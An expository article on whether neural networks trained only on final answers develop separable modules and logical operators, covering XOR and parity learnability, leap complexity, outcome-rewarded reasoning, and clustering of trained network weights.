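# Modules in neural networks trained only on final outputs

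## What is a module, and what does training on final outputs leave undecided?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Engineers rarely specify the steps the network should take to reach an answer. They supply inputs with the correct outputs, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match. Because this procedure checks only the outputs, it leaves open how the network computes them. The network may split the problem into parts and handle each with a different piece of itself, called a module, or it may reach the same answers with no division that a person would recognise. Researchers want to know which of these happens and, where modules exist, whether they carry out logical operations such as AND, negation, or the step from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q".

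### Networks and gradient descent

The basic element of a network is the neuron, or unit. It receives numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by the weight of the connection that carried it, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out that this idea has stayed the same since the field began, although modern networks can have trillions of weights. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer feeds the next. In a dense network, every neuron in one layer can influence every neuron in the next. The design doesn't divide the network into modules, so any modules it has came from training.

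The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, then moves every weight slightly in that direction. The calculation runs from the output back through the layers, so a weight deep inside the network changes only according to its effect on the loss.

Today's language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds its result to it. Some of those results come from attention heads, which select other positions in the text and copy information from them to the current one.

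### What the error signal measures

In final-output training, the network computes an answer from the input in a single pass, and the loss measures only the error of that answer, with no targets for intermediate values. A dense network trained this way is the core case for studying modules, because any intermediate step inside it must have arisen from training to get answers right.

Language models first train on text by predicting each token from those before it. For tokens x₁ to x_T, the loss is −Σ log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), where P is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. Much text spells out its reasoning, so the intermediate results in that text are also targets. If a language model has a part that computes some intermediate value, the model may have learned to produce that value directly from the training text. The activations inside its layers still have no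 targets of their own.

Another training method has the model write out steps first and rewards its final answer. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model already trained on text for correct answers and a fixed format, without constraining the reasoning itself. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its written solutions grew longer and began to include checks of earlier steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) associates rewarding every written step with more faithful stepwise reasoning, but also with instability and needlessly long chains of steps.

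Even when a model writes out its steps, rewarding only the final answer does not determine which steps it writes. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a one-layer transformer and a simple puzzle. The input lists the links of two chains in arbitrary order and names a starting point, and the model must name the end of that point's chain. With one setting of the weights, the model goes straight along the chain. With another, it mostly steps backwards and can take arbitrarily many steps to reach the end. Both settings can get arbitrarily close to the maximum reward.

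### A problem with a hidden step

*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) uses a problem small enough to write out in full. The inputs are three bits and the answer is y = (x₁ XOR x₂) XOR x₃, where XOR, "exclusive or", gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The natural first step is to compute z = x₁ XOR x₂, but training never provides the value of z.

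| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | z (never a target) | y | Use in Li's experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | training |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | training |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | training |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | training |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | held out |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | training |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | held out |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | training |

A network that computes z is easy to build by hand. Each neuron outputs 1 when its weighted sum passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. In the first layer, neuron *a* fires when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.5, which happens when at least one of the two inputs is on. Neuron *b* fires when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5, which happens only when both are on. A third neuron passes x₃ along. In the second layer, one neuron fires when *a* − *b* exceeds 0.5, so its activation equals z. Two more layers combine z and x₃ in the same way to compute y. More generally, *Model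 Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that one can efficiently turn any circuit of logic gates into an equivalent dense network.

A different network stores the table. It has one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of four neurons, one for each row where y is 1. The neuron for row 100 fires when x₁ − x₂ − x₃ exceeds 0.5, which happens only on that row. The neuron for row 111 fires when the sum of the inputs exceeds 2.5, and the other two work similarly. The output neuron fires if any of the four does. This network never computes z, and one cannot recover z from its hidden layer, because no hidden neuron fires on the four rows where y is 0, though z is 1 on two of them and 0 on the other two.

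Both networks are right on all eight rows and have zero loss, so the error signal does not favour either. Gradient descent may still reach one kind of solution more readily, but that depends on the training procedure and has to be tested by experiment. Li trained a dense network on six of the rows and repeated the run 25 times. Every time, accuracy was 100% on the training rows and 0% on the two held-out rows, 100 and 110, so the network had not learned to compute z and then apply a second XOR. A shortcut could explain the errors. In both training rows with x₃ = 0, y equals x₂, and a network that applied this rule to the held-out rows would get both wrong. Success on those rows would have been weaker evidence for the two-step solution than failure is against it, because the hand-built table of four neurons also gets them right.

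Larger networks can differ in the same way. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that take a pixel's position, return its colour, and draw the same picture of a skull. One was produced by an open-ended evolutionary search, the other by gradient descent on the finished picture. Each neuron's activity over all pixels forms a picture, so one can see what every neuron contributes. The evolved network came close to having a single part for each feature of the image. In the network trained by gradient descent, information about one feature was scattered and mixed with information about unrelated features. Kumar and colleagues call this a toy domain, and a comparison of two search methods on single images is little evidence of how common either outcome is in large models.

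Access to every weight does not necessarily settle the matter either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on two-input XOR and tried every way of cutting it down. They found 85 smaller circuits that each computed XOR perfectly. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 different ways.

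### Modules and where they lie

A module is a part of a network that performs one function and can be removed or changed with little effect on the others. Modularity can be structural or functional. Structural modularity is the degree to which connections are dense within groups of neurons and sparse between them. Functional modularity is the degree to which different functions depend on different parts. Structural modularity does not guarantee functional modularity. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built networks from two blocks of 25 neurons, gave each block its own image of a digit, and thinned out the connections between the blocks. The blocks took on clearly separate functions only when very few of those connections were left.

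In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) further split the functional notion into specialisation and reuse, and measure both by masking weights. Specialisation means using different parts for different functions. Reuse means using the same part wherever the same function recurs, as when one multiplier does the multiplication in both a × b and (c + d) × e. Both come in degrees, and a network can have specialisation without reuse. The hand-built network for y is an example, because it contains XOR twice, once for z and once for y. It could hardly reuse a single copy, because a signal passes through each layer of a dense network once, and each layer has its own weights. Reuse needs some way to bring different data to the same weights, such as a loop that runs the signal through them again.

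A module may be a group of neurons, which is the easiest kind to look for. Csordás and colleagues object that neurons can be mere "wires" that carry information, while the weights do the computing. Two functions may then use the same neurons but different weights, in which case the module is a subnetwork, the subset of weights that remains after setting the rest to zero. A module may also occupy a subspace, a set of directions in a layer's activity, each of which can spread over many neurons. For example, z equals *a* − *b* in the first layer of the hand-built network, so z is present there even though no single neuron carries it until the next layer. Conversely, a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, so it doesn't belong to any single function.

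### Removing and swapping parts

Ablation means removing or neutralising part of a network to see which abilities are impaired. Fixing the z neuron of the hand-built network at 0 makes the output a copy of x₃, so the network fails on all four rows where z should be 1. Removing one hidden neuron from the table network makes it fail on only one row. Ablation can therefore distinguish these two networks, even though they give the same outputs when intact.

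Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run into another. For example, when the hand-built network runs on 101, z is 1 and the answer is 0. Replacing the z neuron's activation with the one from a run on 000 changes the output to 1, the correct answer for z = 0 and x₃ = 1. Ablation shows that a part matters, and patching can also show what information it carries. Interchange interventions extend patching to test whether a part plays the role of a named variable in an algorithm.

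Evidence that two functions have separate parts is often a double dissociation, in which removing part A harms function A but spares function B, and removing part B does the reverse. Csordás and colleagues found one in a recurrent network (a network with loops) that adds two pairs of numbers. Without the weights for the first pair, accuracy was 2% on the first pair and 100% on the second. Without the weights for the second pair, it was 99% on the first and 2% on the second. But both pairs call for addition, so a double dissociation can separate two copies of one operation just as well as two different operations.

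Béna and Goodman also warn that in neuroscience, single lesions and the double dissociations built from them have proved insufficient for inferring causes and can bias the result. For example, if a network holds two working copies of a part, removing either one does no harm, so the function appears to depend on neither.

### Formal operators

A formal operator is an operation that a logic or a theory of reasoning specifies. The simplest are truth functions such as AND, OR, NOT and XOR, which take truth values and return a truth value. A short table defines each one completely, so a network that reproduces the table behaves correctly, however it computes the outputs.

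An inference rule takes statements and returns statements. One such rule takes "P and Q" and returns "P". *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 critique of neural networks as models of the mind, uses this rule to contrast two machines. The first writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. The rule depends only on form, so it also works on (A∨B∨C)&(D∨E∨F), from which the machine derives (A∨B∨C). The second machine is a network with one node labelled "A&B" and another labelled "A", wired so that the first excites the second. This network can infer A from A&B, but the node for A&B does not contain the node for A, and the labels have no effect on how the network runs. It needs another connection to infer C from C&D.

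The most demanding kind is a rule over variables, which must hold for any value of those variables. For example, "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" implies that someone introduced Bill to Claire, and the same inference works for any three people. The system has to keep track of which person fills which role, a task known as variable binding. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, explain why this is awkward for a network, which stores everything as lists of numbers. If the code for a sentence is just the sum of the codes for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same code. A table can hold all of XOR, but it cannot list every value that a variable might take, so tests with new values are more informative for rules of this kind than for truth functions.

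### Symbols required, or not

Fodor and Pylyshyn expected that successful reasoning requires such operators. Their main argument concerns systematicity: anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A system that builds both thoughts from the same parts by the same rules has this property by default, whereas a network has it only if it is wired the right way. They allowed that a network could "perfectly well implement" a symbol system, in which case the symbols would explain the reasoning and the network would be the hardware. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds a similar view. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, cite him among those who hold that networks lack built-in support for key features of symbolic computation such as variable binding.

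On this view, good behaviour is not enough. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A plain list would handle it perfectly and might even be the most efficient way to do so. But if every speaker had all four sentences and no others, the list would not explain why. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's counter-argument that having thoughts built out of parts does not guarantee systematicity either. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that one can contrive a symbol system with gaps, but they reply that the gaps require extra rules, whereas a network can have them without any additions.

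The opposing expectation is that a network may reason well without a formal operator. Griffiths and colleagues argue that modern networks combine ideas and generalise about as well as people do when both are judged by the same standard. They think symbols are still useful for describing the problems that minds and networks have to solve, but that the mechanism that solves them need not be symbolic. Loo and colleagues list possible alternatives to a formal operator. A network could have an operator that does only part of the job of AND, one that does all of it but only over a limited range of inputs, or one whose results depend on the statements' content as well as their form. It could even rely on resemblance or on which things tend to occur together. People are not purely formal reasoners either, and often accept an invalid argument because they already believe its conclusion.

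McCoy and colleagues take a position between the two. They propose that ordinary networks learn to store symbolic structure in their activations without being designed to, by combining a code for each element with a code for its role and adding up the combined codes. They report evidence for this in small networks trained to manipulate lists and in seven language models. In one edit, they changed the activations of a model that had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer, and the model continued as if the lawyer were the clever one. Their method replaces the network's code for an input with an artificial one and leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so it gives evidence about how a network keeps track of who fills which role, but much less about whether the network then applies a rule to them.

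## Can a network learn intermediate steps from final answers alone?

Gradient descent reaches a solution through many small improvements, so it finds an intermediate step easily if that step lowers the loss while the rest of the computation is still missing or wrong. Not all problems offer such partial gains, and most of the theorems on this question depend on whether they do.

### The credit problem

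Many chains of intermediate values lead to the same answer. In the XOR chain, a network could compute the opposite of z and then output 1 whenever that value equals x₃. The two reversals cancel, so all eight answers are right. Similarly, when a language model writes out its steps, a later step can make up for a wrong one, so the model may keep earning rewards while it relies on incorrect steps, as Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) point out in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*

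Wrong answers are also hard to learn from. The gradient measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss if all the other weights stayed the same. If the later layers do not yet use z, computing z correctly does not change the loss, so the gradient does not move the earlier layers towards computing it.

### Parity, where partial solutions are worthless

In a parity problem, k hidden bits among n decide the answer, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If we write −1 for a bit that is 1 and +1 for a bit that is 0, XOR becomes multiplication and the parity is the product of the hidden bits. Suppose k is 10 and all inputs are equally likely. Someone who knows nine of the ten hidden bits can't predict the answer better than chance, because the tenth reverses it half of the time. No smaller set of bits correlates with the answer, and neither does any set of ten that contains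 a wrong bit. With n = 50, there are 10,272,278,170 possible sets of ten, and only one correlates with the answer.

Theorists make this precise with statistical queries, in which a learner asks for the average of any bounded function of the input and the answer, and receives it to within an error τ. Gradients are averages of this kind. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that parity defeats such learners because one query can noticeably test only about 1/τ² of the possible hidden sets, so they need either a huge number of queries or extremely precise averages. For fixed k, the number of queries grows at least as fast as nᵏ, according to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025). *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) reports that if the "effective width" of the network's first layer starts below a threshold that grows with the number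 of possible hidden sets, different hidden sets produce the same all-zero gradients, and training cannot progress towards any particular one.

The difficulty comes from the method of learning. Each noise-free example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, so an algorithm that looks at individual examples can solve for the hidden set by elimination. Elimination fails when the answers contain noise, and *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that no known algorithm for that case has a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than k.

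Deep networks can represent the intermediate steps. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) proves that every efficiently computable function is a composition of a moderate number of small functions, each with only a few inputs, and that a deep network of moderate size can approximate such a composition. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every function of this kind from inputs and answers. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that networks whose width grows in proportion to n can represent targets that gradient descent on the full data set cannot learn in polynomially many steps. Both hardness results concern the worst case, so gradient descent may still learn most targets quickly.

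### Staircase functions and leap complexity

The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is much easier to learn, although its last term is a parity of three bits. The bit x₁ correlates with the answer by itself, so the network learns it early. Once the hidden neurons respond to x₁, the network only has to combine it with one new bit to learn x₁x₂, and it can then learn x₁x₂x₃ in the same way. Functions of this shape are called staircases.

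In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) compare a four-term staircase with the single product x₁x₂x₃x₄. At initialisation, the gradient's correlation with the staircase's first term stays constant as n grows. For the product, the correlation with the relevant bits shrinks like n^(−3/2), and the network has to identify all four bits at once.

Their measure of this difference is leap complexity. Write the target as a sum of terms, each the product of the bits in some set S. Put the terms in order and count how many new bits each one introduces. The largest count is the cost of that order, and the leap is the lowest cost that any order achieves:

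Leap = min over orders of maxᵢ |Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)|

| Target | Leap | Conjectured training steps, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | n |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | n |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ | 4 | n³ |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | n³ |

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a dense network needs about n^max(L−1, 1) steps, where L is the leap. The conjecture assumes independent inputs (random bits or Gaussian numbers), a target that depends on a fixed number of them, initial weights with no preferred direction, and a fresh example at every step. It also excludes a few exceptional choices of coefficients. Their theorem covers only two-layer networks with smooth activation functions, a representative class of functions of Gaussian inputs, and a modified procedure that trains one layer after the other. For bits, they tested the conjecture on a target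 with terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits among 100, each term containing the one before. The error fell in separate drops, after roughly n steps for the first term, n³ for each of the next two and n⁴ for the last.

Unlike a pure parity target, a staircase target adds the intermediate products to the answer, so the final error also measures how well the network has learned them. The staircase therefore shows that a network can learn intermediate products without separate labels for them, but only when the answer includes them as added terms.

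Leap also affects how two parts of a network come to differ. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) studies a target that is the sum of two neurons with different weights. The direction midway between them has leap 1, while the direction that separates them has leap 2 and a weaker signal at the start. Training first finds what the neurons have in common and later separates them.

Deeper networks can learn staircases with larger steps. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, consider targets whose long terms are products of a few shorter terms that also occur in the target. One example with eight bits contains x₁x₂ and three other pairs, two products of four bits, and the product of all eight. A network can learn the pairs in its first layer, multiply them in its second to get the four-bit products, and multiply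 those in its third. Ren and colleagues prove that networks whose number of layers grows like log n can learn such targets efficiently this way, and that networks of fixed depth with smooth activations and limited weights cannot even approximate some of them. Their training procedure adjusts one layer at a time, so the theorem does not show that ordinary gradient descent on all layers would put the products in successive layers.

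### A staircase in the loss

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, observed a dense network as it learned 32 tasks whose answers depend on two hidden factors. In each task, one factor was a single bit private to that task, and the other was a parity of three bits that it shared with seven other tasks. The answer was the NAND of the two factors, which is 0 only when both are 1. The network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. It received 96 random bits and a label for the task, but was not told which bits mattered.

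One can calculate the loss at each stage of learning. Both factors are 1 a quarter of the time, so the answer is 1 with probability 3/4. A network that knows neither factor can do no better than predict this probability, which costs

−(3/4) log₂(3/4) − (1/4) log₂(1/4) ≈ 0.81 bits.

With only one factor available, the network's average loss is 0.5 bits. Half of the time, that factor is 0, so the answer is certainly 1 and the loss is 0. The other half of the time, the answer depends on the missing factor, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the loss is 1 bit. With both factors available, the loss is 0. XOR would have no intermediate loss level, because either answer is still equally likely when only one factor is available.

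In the task that Minniti and colleagues examined closely, the network's output reflected the private bit by step 750. The loss then stayed near 0.5 bits for thousands of steps, and the network first classified every test case correctly at step 11,400. Leap complexity suggests the same order, since the private bit can be learned alone while the parity requires three bits together. At the best checkpoint of this single run, the network solved all 32 tasks, but by the end of training its performance had declined on four of them.

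The plateau shows that the network's predictions used one factor before the other, but not that any part of the network computes the three-bit parity. The answer is 0 exactly when the private bit is 1 and the other three bits are 100, 010, 001 or 111. Like the table network for the XOR chain, this network could have a separate neuron for each of these four patterns and reach zero loss without ever computing the parity. Each of the eight tasks could also have its own four neurons, with no reuse of the shared factor. Minniti and colleagues acknowledge that the run does not establish that the network internally executes the factorisation.

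A smooth loss curve is just as ambiguous. When the same researchers trained a network on 64 parities of two bits, some much more common in the data than others, the loss on each parity fell abruptly but at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly.

The data can also change the order in which a network learns the same functions. In another experiment, a simple "parent" task supplied one factor of a harder "child" task. When child tasks were 1.1 times as frequent as their parents, the network learned the child first in none of 96 cases pooled over three runs. When child tasks were five times as frequent, it learned the child first in 73 of the 96. In those 73 cases, the network cannot have built its solution to the child task from a finished solution to the parent task.

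### Rewards for correct final answers

For training that rewards the final answer after written steps, Barzilai and colleagues analyse a simplified model that already has a set of operations and must learn only which one to use at each step. For each operation and step, they define the ratio

ρ = P(correct answer | the model chooses this operation) / P(correct answer | it chooses another).

The expected update is proportional to 1 − 1/ρ. Training therefore favours an operation if choosing it makes success more likely, whether or not it belongs to the intended solution. Suppose ρ is at least 1 + α for the right operation at every step and below 1 for every wrong one, and this stays true as the model improves. Then training finds the right sequence with high probability, in a number of rounds that grows roughly with the square of the sequence's length.

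Whether α is large enough depends on the problem. If each wrong step multiplies the chance of success by 0.8, α is at least 0.25 however long the sequence is. In a parity problem, the model goes through n bits and decides whether to include each one. If it starts by choosing at random, α is only 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, because a right choice helps only if all the other choices are right too.

The result also depends on the starting model. In one example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits. Writing 1 twice always earns the reward, while writing 2 twice earns it only when the prompt is 1. Let p be the probability that the model writes 1 at each step. If it writes 1 first, it succeeds with probability p. If it writes 2 first, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. Writing 1 first is therefore better only when p exceeds 1/3. Barzilai and colleagues prove that a model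 that starts with p below 1/3 ends up writing 2 every time and earning the reward half the time.

Ran-Milo and colleagues study a chain puzzle that either a direct or a wandering procedure can solve. They prove that training on final rewards leads to the direct procedure if enough training examples start near the end of their chain. Those examples need few steps, and the procedure learned from them also works on longer chains. As such examples disappear from the data, learning becomes infeasible, and even after exponentially long training the model behaves almost as it did at the start. The proof applies to a one-layer transformer with a simplified form of attention.

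### Easy examples and intermediate labels

Easy examples also help when the network has to answer at once. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its task with a question: if John plays quarterback and the football game is on Sunday, on what day does John play? To answer, the model must combine the facts in the text with one it has stored, that a quarterback plays football. In the formal version, the network follows k links given in the input, alternating with k links it must learn. Each link is a permutation of N items.

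A transformer with about log₂ k layers can represent the solution. But if every training example has the full length k, either the number of queries or the precision that a statistical-query learner needs grows like N to a power proportional to k, because a partial solution does not correlate with the answer, as with parity. When the data also contain chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially in N and k, whether the lengths come in order or mixed together. An untrained layer averages over all positions and passes on no signal, so the layers learn one after another, each combining two chains from the layer before. The proof uses a transformer with some weights fixed in advance to suit the solution. In an experiment, a standard transformer learned the task from a mixture of lengths 1, 2 and 4, but not from length 4 alone.

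The loss in these experiments still measures only the answer to each question. But the answer to a short question is also an intermediate value in a longer one. Training on both therefore gives the network targets for its intermediate steps, though these targets always come from questions other than the one it is answering.

Labels for simpler features of the same input help even more. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) considers examples with many labels, such as "car", "wheel" and "curved line", where each label is a simple function of simpler ones. A deep network trained layer by layer can learn all of them efficiently without being told which labels depend on which. For any circuit of moderate size, some set of extra labels makes the circuit's output learnable in this way. Learning the output from the final label alone is probably intractable when the circuit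 computes something like a cryptographic function. The theorem requires every example to have all its labels, which Daniely acknowledges is rare in practice. Daniely also suggests that the internet gave language models a vast hierarchy of such labels. If so, finding an intermediate result inside a language model is weaker evidence that networks can learn intermediate steps from final answers than finding the same result in a network trained only on those answers.

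### A condition for generalising to new combinations

Steps that fit the training data may not work on new inputs. Li proved a necessary and sufficient condition for guaranteeing that a network with correct training answers will also be correct on new combinations of familiar parts. The network's structure must match a correct breakdown of the task into parts. On the training data, each internal value must correspond to only one value in that breakdown, and the network must use no more distinct internal values than the breakdown needs. Li checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

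The XOR chain shows how the condition works in a network where one part turns x₁ and x₂ into an internal value h and another part combines h with x₃. The training rows with x₃ = 1 contain all four pairs of x₁ and x₂, and their answers differ whenever z differs, so h must differ between pairs with different z. If h also has only two values, the pairs 01 and 10 must share one, and 00 and 11 must share the other. The network then treats the held-out row 100 like the training row 010 and correctly answers 1, and it treats the held-out row 110 like 000 and correctly answers 0.

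Li built this network and used noise and a penalty on large activations to keep h simple. It got both held-out rows right in all 25 runs, while the ordinary dense network had always failed on them. Dropping any one of the three requirements brought accuracy on those rows back to 0%. For example, without the training rows 001 and 011, h can copy x₂, which fits the four remaining rows but gives the wrong answer on both held-out rows.

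The theorem does not imply that every network that generalises must compute z. Its necessity half assumes that a guarantee requires every part of the network to receive, at test time, only inputs that it received in training, or something equivalent. The proof then takes the network's own computation as the correct breakdown, so the two match automatically. A network can also give correct answers without any guarantee, as the hand-built table of four neurons does on both held-out rows. In Li's successful runs, training produced z, or a relabelled version of it, from final answers alone, but Li had already decided that x₁ and x₂ should be combined before x₃.

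## Do the weights of a trained network fall into separate groups?

In Li's successful runs, the network's design had already separated the part that computed z from the part that used it. In a dense network, researchers have to find out whether training created any such division, and they often don't know which functions to look for. Some researchers therefore search for modules in the weights first, then investigate what those modules do.

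### How to cut a network into groups

Graph clustering treats the network as a graph in which each neuron is a node and each connection is an edge. An edge's weight is the absolute value of the connection's weight, so a strongly negative connection counts as a strong link.

In a good division, most of the heavy edges lie inside groups. The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures this. A neuron's degree is the total weight of its edges, and a group's volume is the sum of its neurons' degrees. For each group, one divides the weight of the edges that leave it by its volume, then adds up the results:

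n-cut = Σᵢ (weight leaving group i) / (volume of group i)

Suppose neurons 1 and 2 feed neurons 3 and 4. The connection from 1 to 3 has weight 3, the one from 2 to 4 has weight −3, and the two crossing connections have weight 1. Every neuron then has degree 4.

| Groups | Edge weight between them | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 2 | 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5 |
| {1} and {2, 3, 4} | 4 | 4/4 + 4/12 ≈ 1.33 |
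| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | 6 | 6/8 + 6/8 = 1.5 |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 8 | 8/8 + 8/8 = 2 |

The best division groups neurons from different layers together. Making each layer its own group gives the worst possible score, because neurons in the same layer have no edges between them.

A thousand neurons can be divided in too many ways to check them all, so researchers use an approximation called spectral clustering. It starts from the graph Laplacian, L = D − A, where A is the table of edge weights and D has the neurons' degrees on its diagonal. Dividing each row of L by that neuron's degree gives the normalised Laplacian. If each neuron is assigned a number, applying the normalised Laplacian replaces it with that number minus the weighted average of the neighbours' numbers.

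In the example, if neurons 1 and 3 hold 1 and neurons 2 and 4 hold −1, the weighted average over neuron 1's neighbours is (3 × 1 + 1 × (−1))/4 = 0.5, so its new number is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The same calculation halves the other three numbers. An assignment that the matrix only rescales is an eigenvector, and the scaling factor, here 0.5, is its eigenvalue. A small eigenvalue means that strongly connected neurons hold similar numbers. The assignment in which all neurons hold the same number has eigenvalue 0, and the other two eigenvalues are 1.5 and 2.

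To find k groups, the algorithm takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, uses each neuron's k numbers as its coordinates, and groups neurons that lie close together. With k = 2, neurons 1 and 3 are at (1, 1) and neurons 2 and 4 are at (1, −1), so the algorithm groups 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, which is the best division in the table.

### Clusters in trained networks

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to dense networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained to classify small images. It replaced an earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). In both papers, a second phase of training pruned the networks, setting 90% of the weights to zero. Some networks were also trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step.

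A few large weights among many small ones can lower the n-cut wherever they are. The researchers therefore compared each network with copies in which they shuffled the weights within every layer. In the four-neuron example, the two large and two small weights can be arranged in six ways. Two of these allow an n-cut of 0.5, and the best n-cut for the other four is about 1.07, so the original arrangement is good but not unusual. The 2020 experiments used four groups, ten networks for each condition and 320 shuffles of each network.

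| Images | Dropout | Mean n-cut, trained | Mean n-cut, shuffled | Networks that beat all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | no | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| Handwritten digits | yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | no | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Photographs of objects | no | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| Photographs of objects | yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

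Untrained networks scored between 2.3 and 2.45, so training and pruning usually left the weights only slightly more grouped than chance would. An n-cut of 2 over four groups means that edges leaving a group make up half of its volume on average. The 2020 paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic". But five of the ten networks trained on photographs without dropout were less clusterable than all their shuffles. The effect of dropout was surprising, because neurons might be expected to spread their connections widely if any of their inputs can be dropped.

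The clusters seem to come from learning rather than from gradient descent itself. When the researchers trained networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, the networks learned nothing, and none was more clusterable than all its shuffled versions. With only 3,000 such images and no dropout, the networks memorised the labels, and each of the ten was more clusterable than all its shuffled versions. Random labels have no sub-tasks for a network to separate, so clusters in the weights are weak evidence that a network has divided its problem into meaningful steps.

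One of the 2021 experiments used a task that does have hidden steps. Each input was a pair of digit images side by side, and the correct answer was the last digit of their sum. The training data did not label the individual digits. For comparison, other networks were given two images of the same digit and trained only to name it. Relative to their shuffles, the networks trained to add were more clusterable than the comparison networks, as one would expect if different neurons handled the two images, but their absolute n-cuts were not lower. Filan and colleagues also tested six large image classifiers that other researchers had trained, and found them reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffles. These were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image and so are not fully dense.

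### From clusters to functions

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether such clusters do anything distinctive by comparing them with random groups of neurons. They split the clusters by layer, then compared each part with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They tested whether each group was important, meaning that removing it damages the network's accuracy, and whether it was coherent, meaning that its neurons respond to the same features of the input.

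Clusters were among the most important groups more often than chance would predict, but the average cluster was not always more important than a random group. The statistical test gives most weight to clusters that rank near the top, so a minority of very important clusters is enough to produce the first result. Clusters were also reliably more coherent than random groups, except in which class of image their neurons responded to. Some of these results came from clusters based only on weights, so the weights contain information about function. However, measuring overall accuracy after removing a cluster does not show which ability suffered, so it cannot establish a double dissociation.

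Béna and Goodman instead fixed the network's structure and measured the functions that developed. Their network has two blocks, each of which receives its own digit image. The network has to report one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether the digits are both even, both odd or mixed. Each block could recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd, but training does not require this division of labour.

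They measured structural modularity with Q, which compares the connections inside blocks with the number expected by chance. If p is the fraction of possible connections between the blocks that actually exist, then

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which is 0 when every connection exists and approaches 0.5 as the blocks separate.

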